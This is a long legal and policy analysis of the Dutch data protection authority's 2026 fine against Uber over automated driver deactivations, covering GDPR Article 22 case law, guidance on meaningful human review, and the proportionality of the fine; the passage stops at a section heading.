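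Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets. It argued that drivers could learn to avoid its fraud checks and that competitors could benefit from its work. The first concern has some merit, because a fraud check becomes less useful once cheats know which limit to stay below.

The appeal court ruled that Uber could not refuse all explanation on this ground. According to BDK Advokati, the GDPR's own exception for the rights of others applies to the right to a copy of personal data, not to information about automated decisions. Dutch law contains a broader exception, but a company can use it only as far as necessary and proportionate. The court held that withholding everything was neither, since Uber could give a partial explanation and still protect its secrets. A list of factors with rough weights is a reasonable compromise, although drivers accused on the basis of dozens of rules might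 still struggle to work out which ones they had triggered.

The court limited the right to an explanation to decisions that fall under Article 22. Article 15 entitles people to information about automated decision-making, including the kinds covered by Article 22, and "at least in those cases" about its logic. The court thought the Dutch wording could also cover partly automated decisions, but it relied on the English and French versions to read the clause narrowly. Metikoš criticises this, arguing that the English and French can also support the broader reading, and notes that the Austrian data protection authority had adopted it in 2020.

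This matters most to drivers like driver 3, to whom Uber did not have to explain the fraud software because a person had taken part in the decision. Yet the suspicion that led to the interview may have come from that software, and a driver needs to understand a suspicion to answer it. A broader right would give drivers the same explanation whether or not an employee reviewed the warning. Under the narrow reading, a company that adds meaningful human review avoids both the restrictions of Article 22 and the duty to explain the software's logic.

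In the data-access case, the drivers won explanations of systems that affected their everyday work, including how Uber matched drivers with rides and set prices. Ekker, quoted in TaxiPoint, said that the judgments against Uber and Ola treated several such systems, including ratings and fraud scores, as automated decision-making under Article 22. Ekker represented the drivers, but Metikoš also reports that the court granted most of their requests. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* describes a later collective action against Uber over ride allocation and pay.

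### The dispute over penalty payments

After the appeal judgment, some drivers still did not have the information they wanted. Three of them went back to the Amsterdam District Court, which ruled on 5 October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply with the judgment for two of them, one from the UK and one from Portugal. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that Uber had explained enough to the third.

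According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent the two drivers more information about its staff's review, but nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the software. The appeal court had already dismissed that review as symbolic. Uber also argued again that the decisions had not been automated and that it needed to protect its security and trade secrets. The district judge, R.A. Dudok van Heel, refused to reopen the question of automation.

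Uber owed €584,000 by the date of the ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day. At that rate, the payments would have started accruing 146 days earlier, in mid-May 2023. They were owed to the drivers and meant to make Uber comply. They were not a GDPR fine, although headlines called them one. Uber asked the judge to suspend or cap the payments, but the judge considered the uncapped amount proportionate because it could give Uber enough incentive to comply.

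The judge also wrote that Uber "may" have been withholding information deliberately to avoid giving insight into its business model. The union emphasized this remark in its press release, but it is only a suspicion, and the judge did not need to establish a motive to find that Uber had disclosed too little. More significantly, six months after a court had told Uber to explain the software, the company was still explaining what its employees did.

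### From three drivers to a general practice

According to TaxiPoint, Uber responded that the appeal judgments concerned only a few drivers whom it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020. This is fair as regards the deactivations, because the court found a breach of Article 22 towards three people, and a civil judgment binds the parties to the case. Driver 3's interview also shows that Uber did not handle every case in the same way.

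Suppose Uber permanently deactivated 1,000 drivers for fraud and interviewed 700 of them first. The three successful drivers could all have been among the other 300. They could also have succeeded if Uber had interviewed almost nobody. The judgments are consistent with both scenarios, but the difference would matter greatly to a regulator assessing how many people an infringement affected and how serious it was.

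The AP could still ask the appeal court's questions about the whole system. It could demand internal instructions, records of how long employees spent on each file, and figures for how often they rejected the software's warnings. If they almost never did, that would suggest they were approving the warnings without real review, though very accurate software would produce the same pattern. Checking a sample of files would help distinguish the two. The GDPR would also require Uber to demonstrate that its practice complied, so describing its protocols would not be enough for the AP, just as it was not enough for the court.

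The AP also examined different blocks from those in the four drivers' case. The drivers complained about permanent deactivation for fraud, while the AP's findings on fraud in August 2026 concern temporary deactivation. The appeal court's reasoning about ended contracts does not apply to a suspension that leaves the contract in place, so the AP needed its own grounds for finding that those suspensions had a significant effect. The CNIL describes the temporary deactivations separately from the blocks for low ratings, and the four drivers' case did not concern anyone whom Uber had removed for a low average rating.

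Part of Uber's defence is that it never made a fraud suspension permanent without human review. The appeal court heard much the same claim about drivers 1, 2 and 4, and found that Uber could not show that the review had been more than symbolic.

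## What counts as a decision and as human review, 2023 to 2026

The Court of Justice had not yet interpreted Article 22 when the Amsterdam appeal court ruled on Uber's reviews in April 2023. It did so eight months later, in a case about credit scores. In 2025 it ruled on the explanation that companies owe people after an automated decision, and the AP published guidance on human review. The conduct for which the AP fined Uber ended in 2022, before all of this. Judgments of the Court of Justice normally apply to earlier conduct too, because they interpret the existing text. The AP's guidance is practical advice, but much of it builds on the European guidelines of 2017.

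### When a credit score is a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It calculates a score that predicts how likely someone is to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice case usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, began when a lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

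OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts. The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA was already making an automated decision when it calculated a score that a lender would draw on "strongly".

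The Court of Justice examined the three conditions of Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. As for the effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice concluded that a score this decisive affects people significantly, and that calculating it is itself a decision under Article 22.

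The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA could then calculate scores without complying with Article 22 and would not have to explain them. The bank might have to give an explanation but usually could not, because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Companies can still use credit scoring after the judgment if one of the exceptions applies. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided an exception. The Court of Justice had said that such a law must contain safeguards and meet the GDPR's other requirements.

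The judgment settled the dispute about whether Article 22(1) is a prohibition or only a right to object. The Court held that it is a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if the person affected never invokes it. A regulator can therefore take into account every driver whom software blocked unlawfully, including those who never complained. Platforms already knew that regulators read the article this way, but there was no binding ruling until December 2023.

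The judgment's meaning is less clear for a fraud warning that an employee checks. If a platform's software warns staff about 1,000 drivers and they block 990 of them, the warning looks much like SCHUFA's score, because it nearly always determines the result. According to a paper from the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, Article 22 applies under the judgment if the outcome depends mainly on the automatically generated score, even when a person makes the final decision.

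This comparison needs care for two reasons. SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies, so neither could or would explain the score. A platform that runs both the software and the review has all the information, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise in the same way. Staff might also block 990 of 1,000 flagged drivers because the software is accurate and they have confirmed each warning. The Court did not consider how a careful review would affect its conclusion, because it was asked about a lender assumed to rely heavily on the score.

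The AP still considers real human review decisive. In its October 2024 advice on the Dutch tax authority's selection software, it accepted that software may select risky cases without specific legislation if a person then meaningfully assesses them and the authority has dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand. The judgment has nevertheless made it riskier for a company to assume that having an employee at the end of the process is enough.

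### What explanation a company owes

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer, CK, whom an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated CK as not creditworthy. CK asked how the agency had reached this result, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered it to explain. Dun & Bradstreet claimed that a trade secret exempted it from saying more.

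An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019. Dun & Bradstreet had told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, which was not enough for her to understand the score. The company provided nothing further after the ruling. The city council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK had to go to court again.

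The information also appeared to be wrong. The score the company had sent CK showed very good credit, but the phone operator had refused her for poor credit. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check its answer. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required and what to do about trade secrets.

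The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated system works and how it produced the result in their case. It reasoned that people cannot properly exercise their rights to state their view on an automated decision and to contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. The Court used recital 71, which mentions such an explanation, to interpret Article 15, which is binding.

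A company must explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that in a case like CK's it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

That approach would work well for driver ratings. Suppose a platform averages a driver's last 100 ratings and blocks anyone below 4.5. A driver with 86 five-star and 14 one-star ratings has an average of 4.44. The platform could explain that the driver would have stayed above the threshold if two of the one-star ratings had been five stars. The driver would then know which ratings to dispute. A fraud warning needs a longer explanation, but the platform could still identify the trips that triggered it and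 say whether the software would have issued the warning without them.

If a company thinks that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which checks the claim, weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied people access if it would endanger a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule. Uber had raised a similar objection in Amsterdam, where the appeal court ordered a partial explanation. The Court's 2025 judgment supports that kind of solution.

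The procedure can be very slow. More than five years passed between CK's first victory in court and the Court of Justice's judgment, and the case then had to return to Vienna. A driver who has lost their income needs an explanation much sooner. The judgment concerns decisions under Article 22, so it does not clearly help someone like driver 3 in the Amsterdam case, whom Uber interviewed before permanently deactivating the account.

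In April 2026 the AP opened a consultation on 31 pages of draft guidelines meant to put the right to explanation into practice. PPC Land reports that the draft covers how trade secrets can limit disclosure. According to *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, a central theme is the difference between general and specific explanations. For the platform in the example, a general explanation might cover the 4.5 threshold and the number of ratings averaged, while a specific one would cover the 14 one-star ratings that led to this driver's block. The AP wants explanations to help people contest the decision and check whether their data are accurate and lawfully used.

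People also have to know that they can ask for a human to step in. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights* (2026) reports on a survey that the research firm Invior conducted for the AP. Nearly two in five respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes an important decision about them. The survey covered residents of the Netherlands in general, so the figure for platform drivers could differ. The finding still supports the Working Party's argument for a prohibition that protects people without their having to ask.

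### The AP's tests for human review

The AP published a 22-page draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), for consultation in March 2025. It drew on the European guidelines, academic research, some court decisions and the experience of its own staff. The final version followed on 23 July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), it covers the people who review decisions, the technology they use, the process they follow and the way the organisation supervises it. Five tests from the draft are especially useful for judging a platform's review of driver accounts:

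- Authority: the reviewer can overrule the software and does not have to fear punishment for doing so.
- Information: the reviewer has all the data relevant to the decision, can consider circumstances that the software ignored, and can ask the person for more where necessary.
- Time: the reviewer has long enough for a decision of that seriousness.
- Training: the reviewer understands broadly how the software reaches its results, when it is likely to be wrong and how to reject them.
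- Actual use of the power to overrule: reviewers reject the software's results when they should, and the organisation monitors how often they do.

The AP set no minimum review time, because the time needed depends on the decision. It warned that daily quotas and targets can leave reviewers too little time. It also warned against treating the document as a checklist, so failing one test does not automatically make a review meaningless. This is sensible, but it leaves companies unsure how the AP would treat a well-trained reviewer who has only a minute for each case.

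The AP's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises the responses to its consultation on meaningful human intervention. Some respondents asked what exactly a "decision" is and when it affects someone significantly, and several asked about the legal status of the guidance. The AP left the questions about decisions and their effects out of the final version and promised further work on the meaning of "significantly affected". Its announcement *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) describes the guidance as practical help for organisations that want to set up human review.

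Two weeks after publishing the final version, the AP applied it to the Dutch tax authority. The tax authority used more than 100 software tools to select tax returns and other cases for attention. It reported human intervention for more than three quarters of them and none for almost 15%. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an annex to its letter, the AP told the tax authority to find out whether the intervention was meaningful. The AP wrote that time pressure or an unclear computer system could hinder an employee so much that a decision would still count as solely automated.

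Although the letter concerns taxpayers, it also helps in assessing temporary blocks on drivers. The AP wrote that some extra effort or a light check does not normally affect someone significantly. It was more concerned about effects that last, recur or carry over into other situations. By that reasoning, a driver who loses ten minutes confirming their identity has a weak case under Article 22, while one whom the software suspends for two days every month has a much stronger case, especially if each suspension makes the next more likely.

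### Three ways to review a fraud warning

Three invented designs show how the tests work. In each, a platform's software warns that a driver may be taking deliberate detours.

In the simplest design, the software blocks the driver's account immediately and no employee looks at the case. The platform then fails every test, however accurate its software is. Unless an exception in Article 22 applies, the block would be unlawful even if drivers could appeal to a person afterwards.

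Another platform employs someone who approves 300 warnings an hour, which leaves 12 seconds for each. The employee sees the driver's name beside a red fraud score and can click either "block" or "dismiss". The employee has formal authority to overrule the software, but 12 seconds is too short to study a route and consider why the driver left it. The AP also warns that a red score can suggest guilt and that people tend to hold on to the information they see first. A court or regulator would probably treat these decisions as solely automated.

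The same speed could be enough if the software flagged drivers whose licences had expired, because an employee can compare the expiry date with today's date in a few seconds. Reviewing a suspicion of fraud takes more information and time, because the employee must judge why the driver did something.

The third platform sends the driver details of the suspicious trips and asks for an explanation before it blocks the account. A trained employee then compares the driver's answer with the map, traffic reports and passenger complaints, and writes down the reasons for the decision. If the employee can dismiss the warning and sometimes does, this should count as meaningful human review. It is close to what the Amsterdam appeal court found lacking in the cases of drivers 1, 2 and 4.

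A careful review takes much longer. In the earlier example of 10,000 drivers, 198 of the 288 warnings concerned honest drivers. At 300 an hour, one employee could approve all the warnings in less than an hour. At 20 minutes each, the work would take 96 hours, or about two and a half weeks of full-time work. That is an expense for the platform, but it seems feasible for a company with 10,000 drivers.

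It is harder to decide what to do while the driver prepares an answer. If the platform leaves the account active, a dishonest driver can keep overcharging passengers. If the software suspends the account until the review is over, the suspension may be an automated decision with a significant effect. The AP told the tax authority that significant effects should begin only after meaningful human review. A platform could have an employee quickly decide whether the evidence justifies a suspension, and have a colleague hear the driver soon afterwards. For a deliberate detour, it could also withhold the disputed part of the fare and let the driver continue working. An automatic deduction could raise the same legal question, however, if the amounts were large enough.

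### Whether people correct the software's mistakes

A person can notice things that a program cannot take into account. In one example from the AP, software flags a warehouse employee for arriving late, but a manager can see that the employee had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma makes an amount look suspiciously high, and a reviewer recognises the typing error. These examples do not show how often reviewers catch such mistakes in practice.

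The studies the AP cites are less encouraging. A British study found that police officers in London trusted live facial recognition three times more often than was justified. A 2021 study by Green and Chen found that people were more likely to judge something a risk when software showed them a risk score. This is evidence that a score influences reviewers, but not that it leads them to wrong conclusions, because an accurate score should change people's minds. Still, a platform cannot treat a reviewer's opinion as independent if the reviewer has already seen the score.

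Human reviewers at Polish job centres had formal authority to correct the profiles that software assigned to unemployed people, but were reluctant to use it. Their handbook stated that the system would record every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to make corrections because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overruled the software. Some may have agreed with it, but the warning gave them a good reason to leave a profile unchanged when they disagreed.

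The pressure can also come from the pace of work. The AP quotes Wagner's research on people who moderated posts that software had flagged on a large social network. They were poorly paid and typically had only a few seconds for each post. Wagner concluded that the company employed them partly to give the impression of human control where there was very little. Decisions about driver accounts are different, but a fraud team with a target of several hundred cases an hour would work under similar conditions.

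None of these studies concerned drivers, and they measured different things, so they don't show what share of mistaken blocks a platform's reviewers would catch. The earlier example can still illustrate what a good reviewer needs to do. Without review, 198 of the 288 blocks, or about 69%, are mistaken. Suppose a reviewer dismisses 80% of the warnings about honest drivers and, by mistake, 10% of those about cheats. The platform then blocks about 40 honest drivers and 81 cheats, so about a third of its blocks are mistaken.

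Now suppose the reviewer has no time to read the files and dismisses 5% of warnings at random. The platform blocks about 188 honest drivers and 86 cheats, so 69% of blocks are still mistaken. A review is useful only if it separates honest drivers from cheats, and this one overruled the software 14 times without making the decisions any more accurate. If the platform reported only how often its staff overruled the software, this review would look better than one that never did, but the remaining drivers would be no better protected.

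The AP suggests several ways to find out whether reviewers can do this. An organisation can ask them to decide some cases before they see the software's result. It can mix in randomly chosen people whom the software did not flag, so that reviewers cannot assume every case has a problem. It can also plant errors and count how many the reviewers notice. If a platform adds 50 invented warnings about innocent trips and its staff dismiss 45, the review probably helps. If they approve 45, the platform has a serious problem even if its software is usually right. Planted warnings should never lead to a real block.

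Reviewers can also make a good system worse. The AP notes that they have their own prejudices and sometimes distrust software that is more accurate than they are. A reviewer might believe one driver's explanation but reject the same explanation from a driver with a foreign accent. Software that applied the same rule to both would treat them alike on this point. This is a fair argument for clear criteria and for checks on reviewers' work, but a less convincing one for removing reviewers, because software can also discriminate, for example when it relies on prejudiced passenger ratings.

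Another objection is that human review can shift blame onto the reviewer. The researchers Green and Wagner warned at a 2024 event on human oversight that reviewers may have to answer for harm caused by a badly designed system or by the decision to use it. An employee with 12 seconds per case is easy to blame when an honest driver loses an account. The AP therefore insists that the organisation remains responsible. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle data, published a report on common mistaken assumptions about human oversight, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

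The case for human review is strongest when the decision is serious, the software often makes mistakes and the driver has information the software lacks. Fraud warnings about detours meet all three conditions. A low average rating is harder to review, because the reviewer could correct little without passengers' comments, trip records and the driver's account.

### Earlier cases under Article 22

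Regulators and courts had applied Article 22 several times before the AP fined Uber. Italy's data protection authority had fined two food delivery platforms, Foodinho and Deliveroo. These cases are the closest in subject because they also concerned people who work through an app.

Many of the more recent cases concerned credit. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority ruled that certain automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22. Two months later, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on potential customers before visiting their homes.

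The German cases ended in orders to explain a score or change a practice, which can matter more to the people affected than a fine paid to the state. An applicant who learns why a score is low can correct the data and apply again. But an order mainly affects what a company does next, and Uber had already stopped the conduct before the AP's decision, so an order to stop would have achieved little.

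In a 2023 case cited by the AP, an Austrian court held that an organisation must train and instruct its staff not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically. This fits the appeal court's criticism of Uber that year, since both courts wanted to know what employees contributed to the decision. In August 2025 the AP raised much the same question with the Dutch tax authority, but it requested a plan by 1 December and did not impose a fine at that stage. The tax authority still had to establish whether its reviews were meaningful, whereas the AP had completed its investigation of Uber and found that no person was involved in the blocks.

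## The August 2026 decision and Uber's answer

The AP made its decision against Uber B.V. and Uber Technologies Inc. on 17 August 2026. On 21 August, Sterling reported on a copy of the decision that Reuters had reviewed, and the AP confirmed the fine later that day. According to PPC Land, the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a computer should not make decisions with major consequences on its own and that a human should have looked at these decisions first.

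The full decision does not appear to be public. PPC Land writes that the AP published it on 21 August, but its article also refers to "the decision as summarised", and the EDPB summary of 8 October directs readers to a news item. The text of the 2024 decision on data transfers is available, with names and other details removed.

The AP may also publish the new decision. The *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* (2026), a Dutch law of June 2026, requires the AP to publish its sanction decisions, though it can withhold material such as trade secrets. The AP must wait at least ten working days after informing the offender, and longer if the offender asks a judge for interim relief. The duty took effect on 1 September, so it is unclear whether it covers a decision taken two weeks earlier. There are no reports that Uber has asked a judge to stop publication. Even if the AP publishes the decision,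 it probably won't publish the investigators' report, because under its disclosure policy (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) it normally keeps such reports private when they lead to a fine.

Without the text of the decision, we cannot know how the AP established that no employee took part, how long the suspensions lasted, how many drivers the software blocked or which legal defences Uber raised during the investigation. Uber's known answers come from statements to journalists, and what it wrote to the AP may be fuller and more precise.

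### Temporary blocks for suspected fraud

The AP found that software alone temporarily deactivated drivers it flagged for suspected fraud. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The AP considered the effect significant because a blocked driver cannot give rides or earn money.

Uber replied that these suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate such accounts without human review. Neither statement contradicts the finding, because the software could have imposed the first suspension by itself even if an employee reviewed every file before a permanent deactivation. The public summaries contain no finding that software permanently removed anyone for fraud, so in its second statement Uber denied an accusation that the AP does not seem to have made.

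The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether, in law, a brief suspension significantly affects a driver. It is also partly factual, because neither Uber nor the AP has published how long the suspensions lasted, and "usually" means that some may have been long.

### Temporary blocks for low ratings

The AP applied the same two grounds to drivers whom the software temporarily deactivated for low passenger ratings. Uber's remark about brief suspensions concerned fraud, and none of its reported statements specifically address this finding, so it is unclear whether Uber disputes the facts or the law.

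Uber would find it harder to defend blocks for low ratings as brief. A blocked driver can't give rides and so receives no new ratings, which means the average can't recover during the block. The block must end some other way, such as through a fixed waiting period, a training course or an employee's decision, but the public summaries don't include this detail. A driver whose ratings stayed low after returning to work also risked permanent deactivation.

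### Permanent blocks for persistently low ratings

Uber disputes the AP's finding that software permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation decisions.

Uber and the AP may be describing the same procedure in different terms. Suppose software listed ten drivers a month and an employee closed all ten accounts without opening a file. Uber could call that a human decision, while the AP could call it solely automated under the European guidelines. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) would fit this reading because it reports a lack of "adequate" human review. The CNIL's phrase suggests that no human was involved at all, and it deserves more weight because the CNIL examined the draft decision. A court could settle much of the question from Uber's records of who closed each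 account, when, and with what information.

*Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) instead reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which would come close to admitting that it once did. The article takes its direct quotation of Uber's spokesperson from Reuters, so "no longer" may be a loose paraphrase of "never". The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* then repeated "no longer" as something Uber had told DutchNews. The Reuters wording is the safer guide to Uber's position.

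### Information for drivers

The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions. AP spokesman Mark Schenkel said drivers were not given enough information about the reasons for the deactivations to properly understand or challenge them (Newman, 2026, *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*).

Schenkel describes what a driver needs to know after a block, while Article 13 covers what the company discloses beforehand. A driver who already knows that software looks for abandoned trips is more likely to understand a later message about suspected fraud. But if the AP relied only on Article 13, its finding should rest mainly on Uber's general information, such as its privacy statement. The earlier €10 million fine also concerned that statement, but for other problems, including vague retention periods.

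Uber's reported statements do not directly address this finding either. Uber says drivers could dispute suspensions, but that is of limited use to a driver who does not know what to dispute. The texts Uber showed drivers between 2018 and 2022 should establish most of the facts, but whether they gave "meaningful information about the logic involved" is a legal question.

Part of this finding depends on the others, because the duty to explain a system's logic is tied to Article 22. If a court held that Article 22 did not cover the short suspensions, Uber would also have a stronger argument that it did not have to explain the software behind them.

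### The figure of 126 drivers

Uber argues that its practices affected only a small number of drivers, and says it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If that figure is right, it is about one for every 950 of the roughly 120,000 European drivers that the AP counted in the €10 million case.

The figure of 126 covers one reason for deactivation in one year and excludes every suspension for suspected fraud, so it is of little use for judging the fraud checks. If the software suspended a hypothetical 1% of 120,000 drivers for suspected fraud each year, that would be 1,200 drivers, almost ten times as many.

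The AP's case also covers 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022. If each of the five years had 126 deactivations for low ratings, as 2021 did, the total would be 630. However, 2021 may not have been typical, because pandemic restrictions kept many passengers at home for part of the year. Sterling also doesn't specify whether the 126 include temporary deactivations. If they don't, the figure omits drivers whom Uber suspended for low ratings and later reinstated.

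The figure could be too high for this case because Uber's "Europe" may include Britain and Switzerland, which were both outside the EU in 2021.

The number also does not show whether employees or software made the 126 decisions. Any decision made by software may have breached Article 22, but those that employees made after a real review did not. The number matters more for the seriousness of the infringement, and so for the amount of the fine, than for whether Uber broke the law.

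### Was a short block serious enough?

Uber has said publicly that fraud suspensions were usually brief, but no report quotes it as arguing that this put them outside Article 22. That argument has some support. The European guidelines and the AP's 2025 letter to the Dutch tax authority both give more weight to lasting effects, and the Amsterdam district court seems to have thought in 2021 that a temporary block was not serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

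If a driver earns €150 in a ten-hour day, a half-hour suspension costs €7.50 and a three-day suspension costs €450. The shorter suspension is hard to compare with losing a contract, but the longer one could leave the driver unable to pay the rent. The AP's reported reason, that a blocked driver cannot earn, applies to both. Taken literally, it would make even a five-minute block significant, so a court might want a more precise limit.

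Such a limit would not necessarily clear Uber of the fraud finding. Uber would still have to show how many suspensions were short and how often the same drivers were suspended again, because a driver who is suspended for half an hour every Friday night has a better case than one who is suspended for half an hour once. The argument also does not help Uber defend permanent deactivations.

### Was automation necessary for the contract?

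No report shows Uber arguing that it needed automated blocks to perform its contracts with drivers. Uber made a similar argument about sending drivers' data to the United States, and the AP rejected it in 2024.

Uber's own figure makes the argument hard to sustain for ratings. At 20 minutes per file, reviewing 126 drivers takes 42 hours, or about a week's work for one employee per year. Reviewing temporary blocks would add to that, but Uber also says it never automated permanent deactivations. If people could decide the most serious cases, Uber would have trouble explaining why software had to decide the others.

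The argument is stronger for suspected fraud. A driver who is overcharging passengers can continue until an employee reviews the file, and warnings may arrive in large numbers at night. Uber would still have to explain why less intrusive measures, such as withholding the disputed part of a fare, would not work. Even if a court accepted that automation was necessary, Uber would have to provide the safeguards in Article 22(3).

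### Was a later appeal enough?

Uber has said that drivers could appeal, but it is not known to have said that this is sufficient under Article 22. Reports differ on which period Uber meant. TechSpot reports that affected drivers could appeal, while Gore-Langton describes appeals as part of Uber's current policies. PersonalData.io denies that drivers could appeal, and the public documents do not establish whether they could from 2018 to 2022.

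Even a good appeal procedure would not be a complete defence, because Uber would still need one of the exceptions in Article 22. No person looks at the file unless the driver appeals, and many drivers may never do so, particularly if the block lasts a few hours or they do not understand the reason for it.

Uber could argue that the suspension was provisional and that the real decision came when an employee considered the appeal. The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment makes this argument difficult, because the Court treated a credit score as a decision even though a bank still had to act on it. A suspension stops a driver's income from Uber immediately.

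Drivers' appeals to an employee would help Uber's case more if Uber also relied on the contract exception. It could then argue that it had to suspend drivers suspected of fraud at once and that an employee heard them soon afterwards. This looks like its best legal defence of the fraud suspensions, but it would need evidence that the appeals were quick and that employees sometimes restored accounts. In 2023, Uber gave the Amsterdam appeal court no such evidence about its fraud reviews.

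### Discontinued policies and the CNIL's part

In a statement carried by the American television station WPXI, Uber also complains that the AP examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The AP agrees that Uber has stopped the violations, according to the EDPB summary. A regulator can still fine a company for conduct that has ended.

Uber's statement is consistent with its claim that it never automated permanent deactivations if the policies it discontinued were the ones on temporary blocks. No report gives the date of the change or describes the new procedure in detail. TechSpot reports that Uber's current process includes human reviews and stronger safeguards, but does not say whether an employee now looks at a fraud warning before the account goes offline. The AP's statement that the violations have stopped does not necessarily mean that it approves of the present system,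 since the public summaries do not report that the AP tested it.

The CNIL, which had worked with the AP throughout the case, published its own notice on 24 August. The AP coordinated the final decision with other European regulators, according to PPC Land. None of the summaries mentions a formal objection or a dispute before the EDPB, so the draft probably passed without either.

### Reactions

PersonalData.io told Reuters it was pleased with the decision. In its press release of 22 August, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority*, it called the blocks an example of "dehumanizing algorithmic management".

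Apart from Uber's own answer, industry reaction came mostly through the specialist press. PPC Land, which covers digital advertising, warned that the same reasoning could apply to account suspensions, eligibility checks and dynamic pricing. The warning is sound for suspensions that cut off someone's livelihood, but a slightly higher price for a single purchase would rarely affect a person as much. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* called the violation "clear under EU law". That is a fair view of permanent deactivation if the AP is right about the facts, but it is too confident about very short suspensions.

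Reuters did not report any government's response to this fine. It noted that President Donald Trump had criticised European fines on American technology companies in general, and that in April a State Department official had said that nothing strained transatlantic economic ties more than such fines.

### Errors in the coverage

Gore-Langton, The Next Web and CTV News' *Netherlands fines Uber 825m euros for suspending driver accounts* wrongly say the incidents took place from 2020 to 2022, which leaves out two years of the conduct under investigation. The EDPB summary, Reuters, Xinhua and the Associated Press story carried by WPXI give the period as 2018 to 2022. The mistake may come from the date of the complaint, which the CNIL received in 2020.

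The OECD's *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, repeats the wrong dates. It also locates the drivers in the Netherlands, but the complaints came from French drivers, and Reuters describes the incidents as European.

Other reports describe the law or the decision imprecisely. The Associated Press writes that EU privacy rules prohibit fully automated decision-making, but omits the limits and exceptions in Article 22. CTV News calls the decision a "judgement", although it comes from a regulator and no court has reviewed it. Gore-Langton mentions only suspected fraud as a reason for the suspensions and omits the drivers whom Uber's software blocked for low ratings.

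## How the amount was set and whether it is proportionate

Uber's claim that the fine is disproportionate is a legal objection, because Article 83 of the GDPR requires every fine to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A fine can therefore be unlawfully high even if the company broke the law. The article sets no minimum or fixed amount for any infringement. It lists factors for regulators to weigh and sets a maximum, below which they have wide discretion.

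### The factors and the ceiling

Regulators must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, including how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. They also consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, what kinds of data it used, what it did to limit the damage, how far it was responsible and whether it had broken the rules before. Other factors are its cooperation, how the regulator found out, its compliance with earlier orders and any approved code of conduct it follows. Regulators can also consider anything else relevant, such as money the company made or saved through the infringement.

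The GDPR sets two ceilings for fines. For breaches of duties such as data security, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of people's rights, it is €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher. The higher ceiling covers Articles 13 and 22, so it applies to both of the AP's findings against Uber.

The AP puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, according to PPC Land, which makes the 4% ceiling about €1.78 billion. The fine of €824,990,000 is about 46% of that ceiling and 1.85% of turnover, or just under a week of revenue. It would also have been within the 2% ceiling of €890 million.

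### Whose turnover, and from which year

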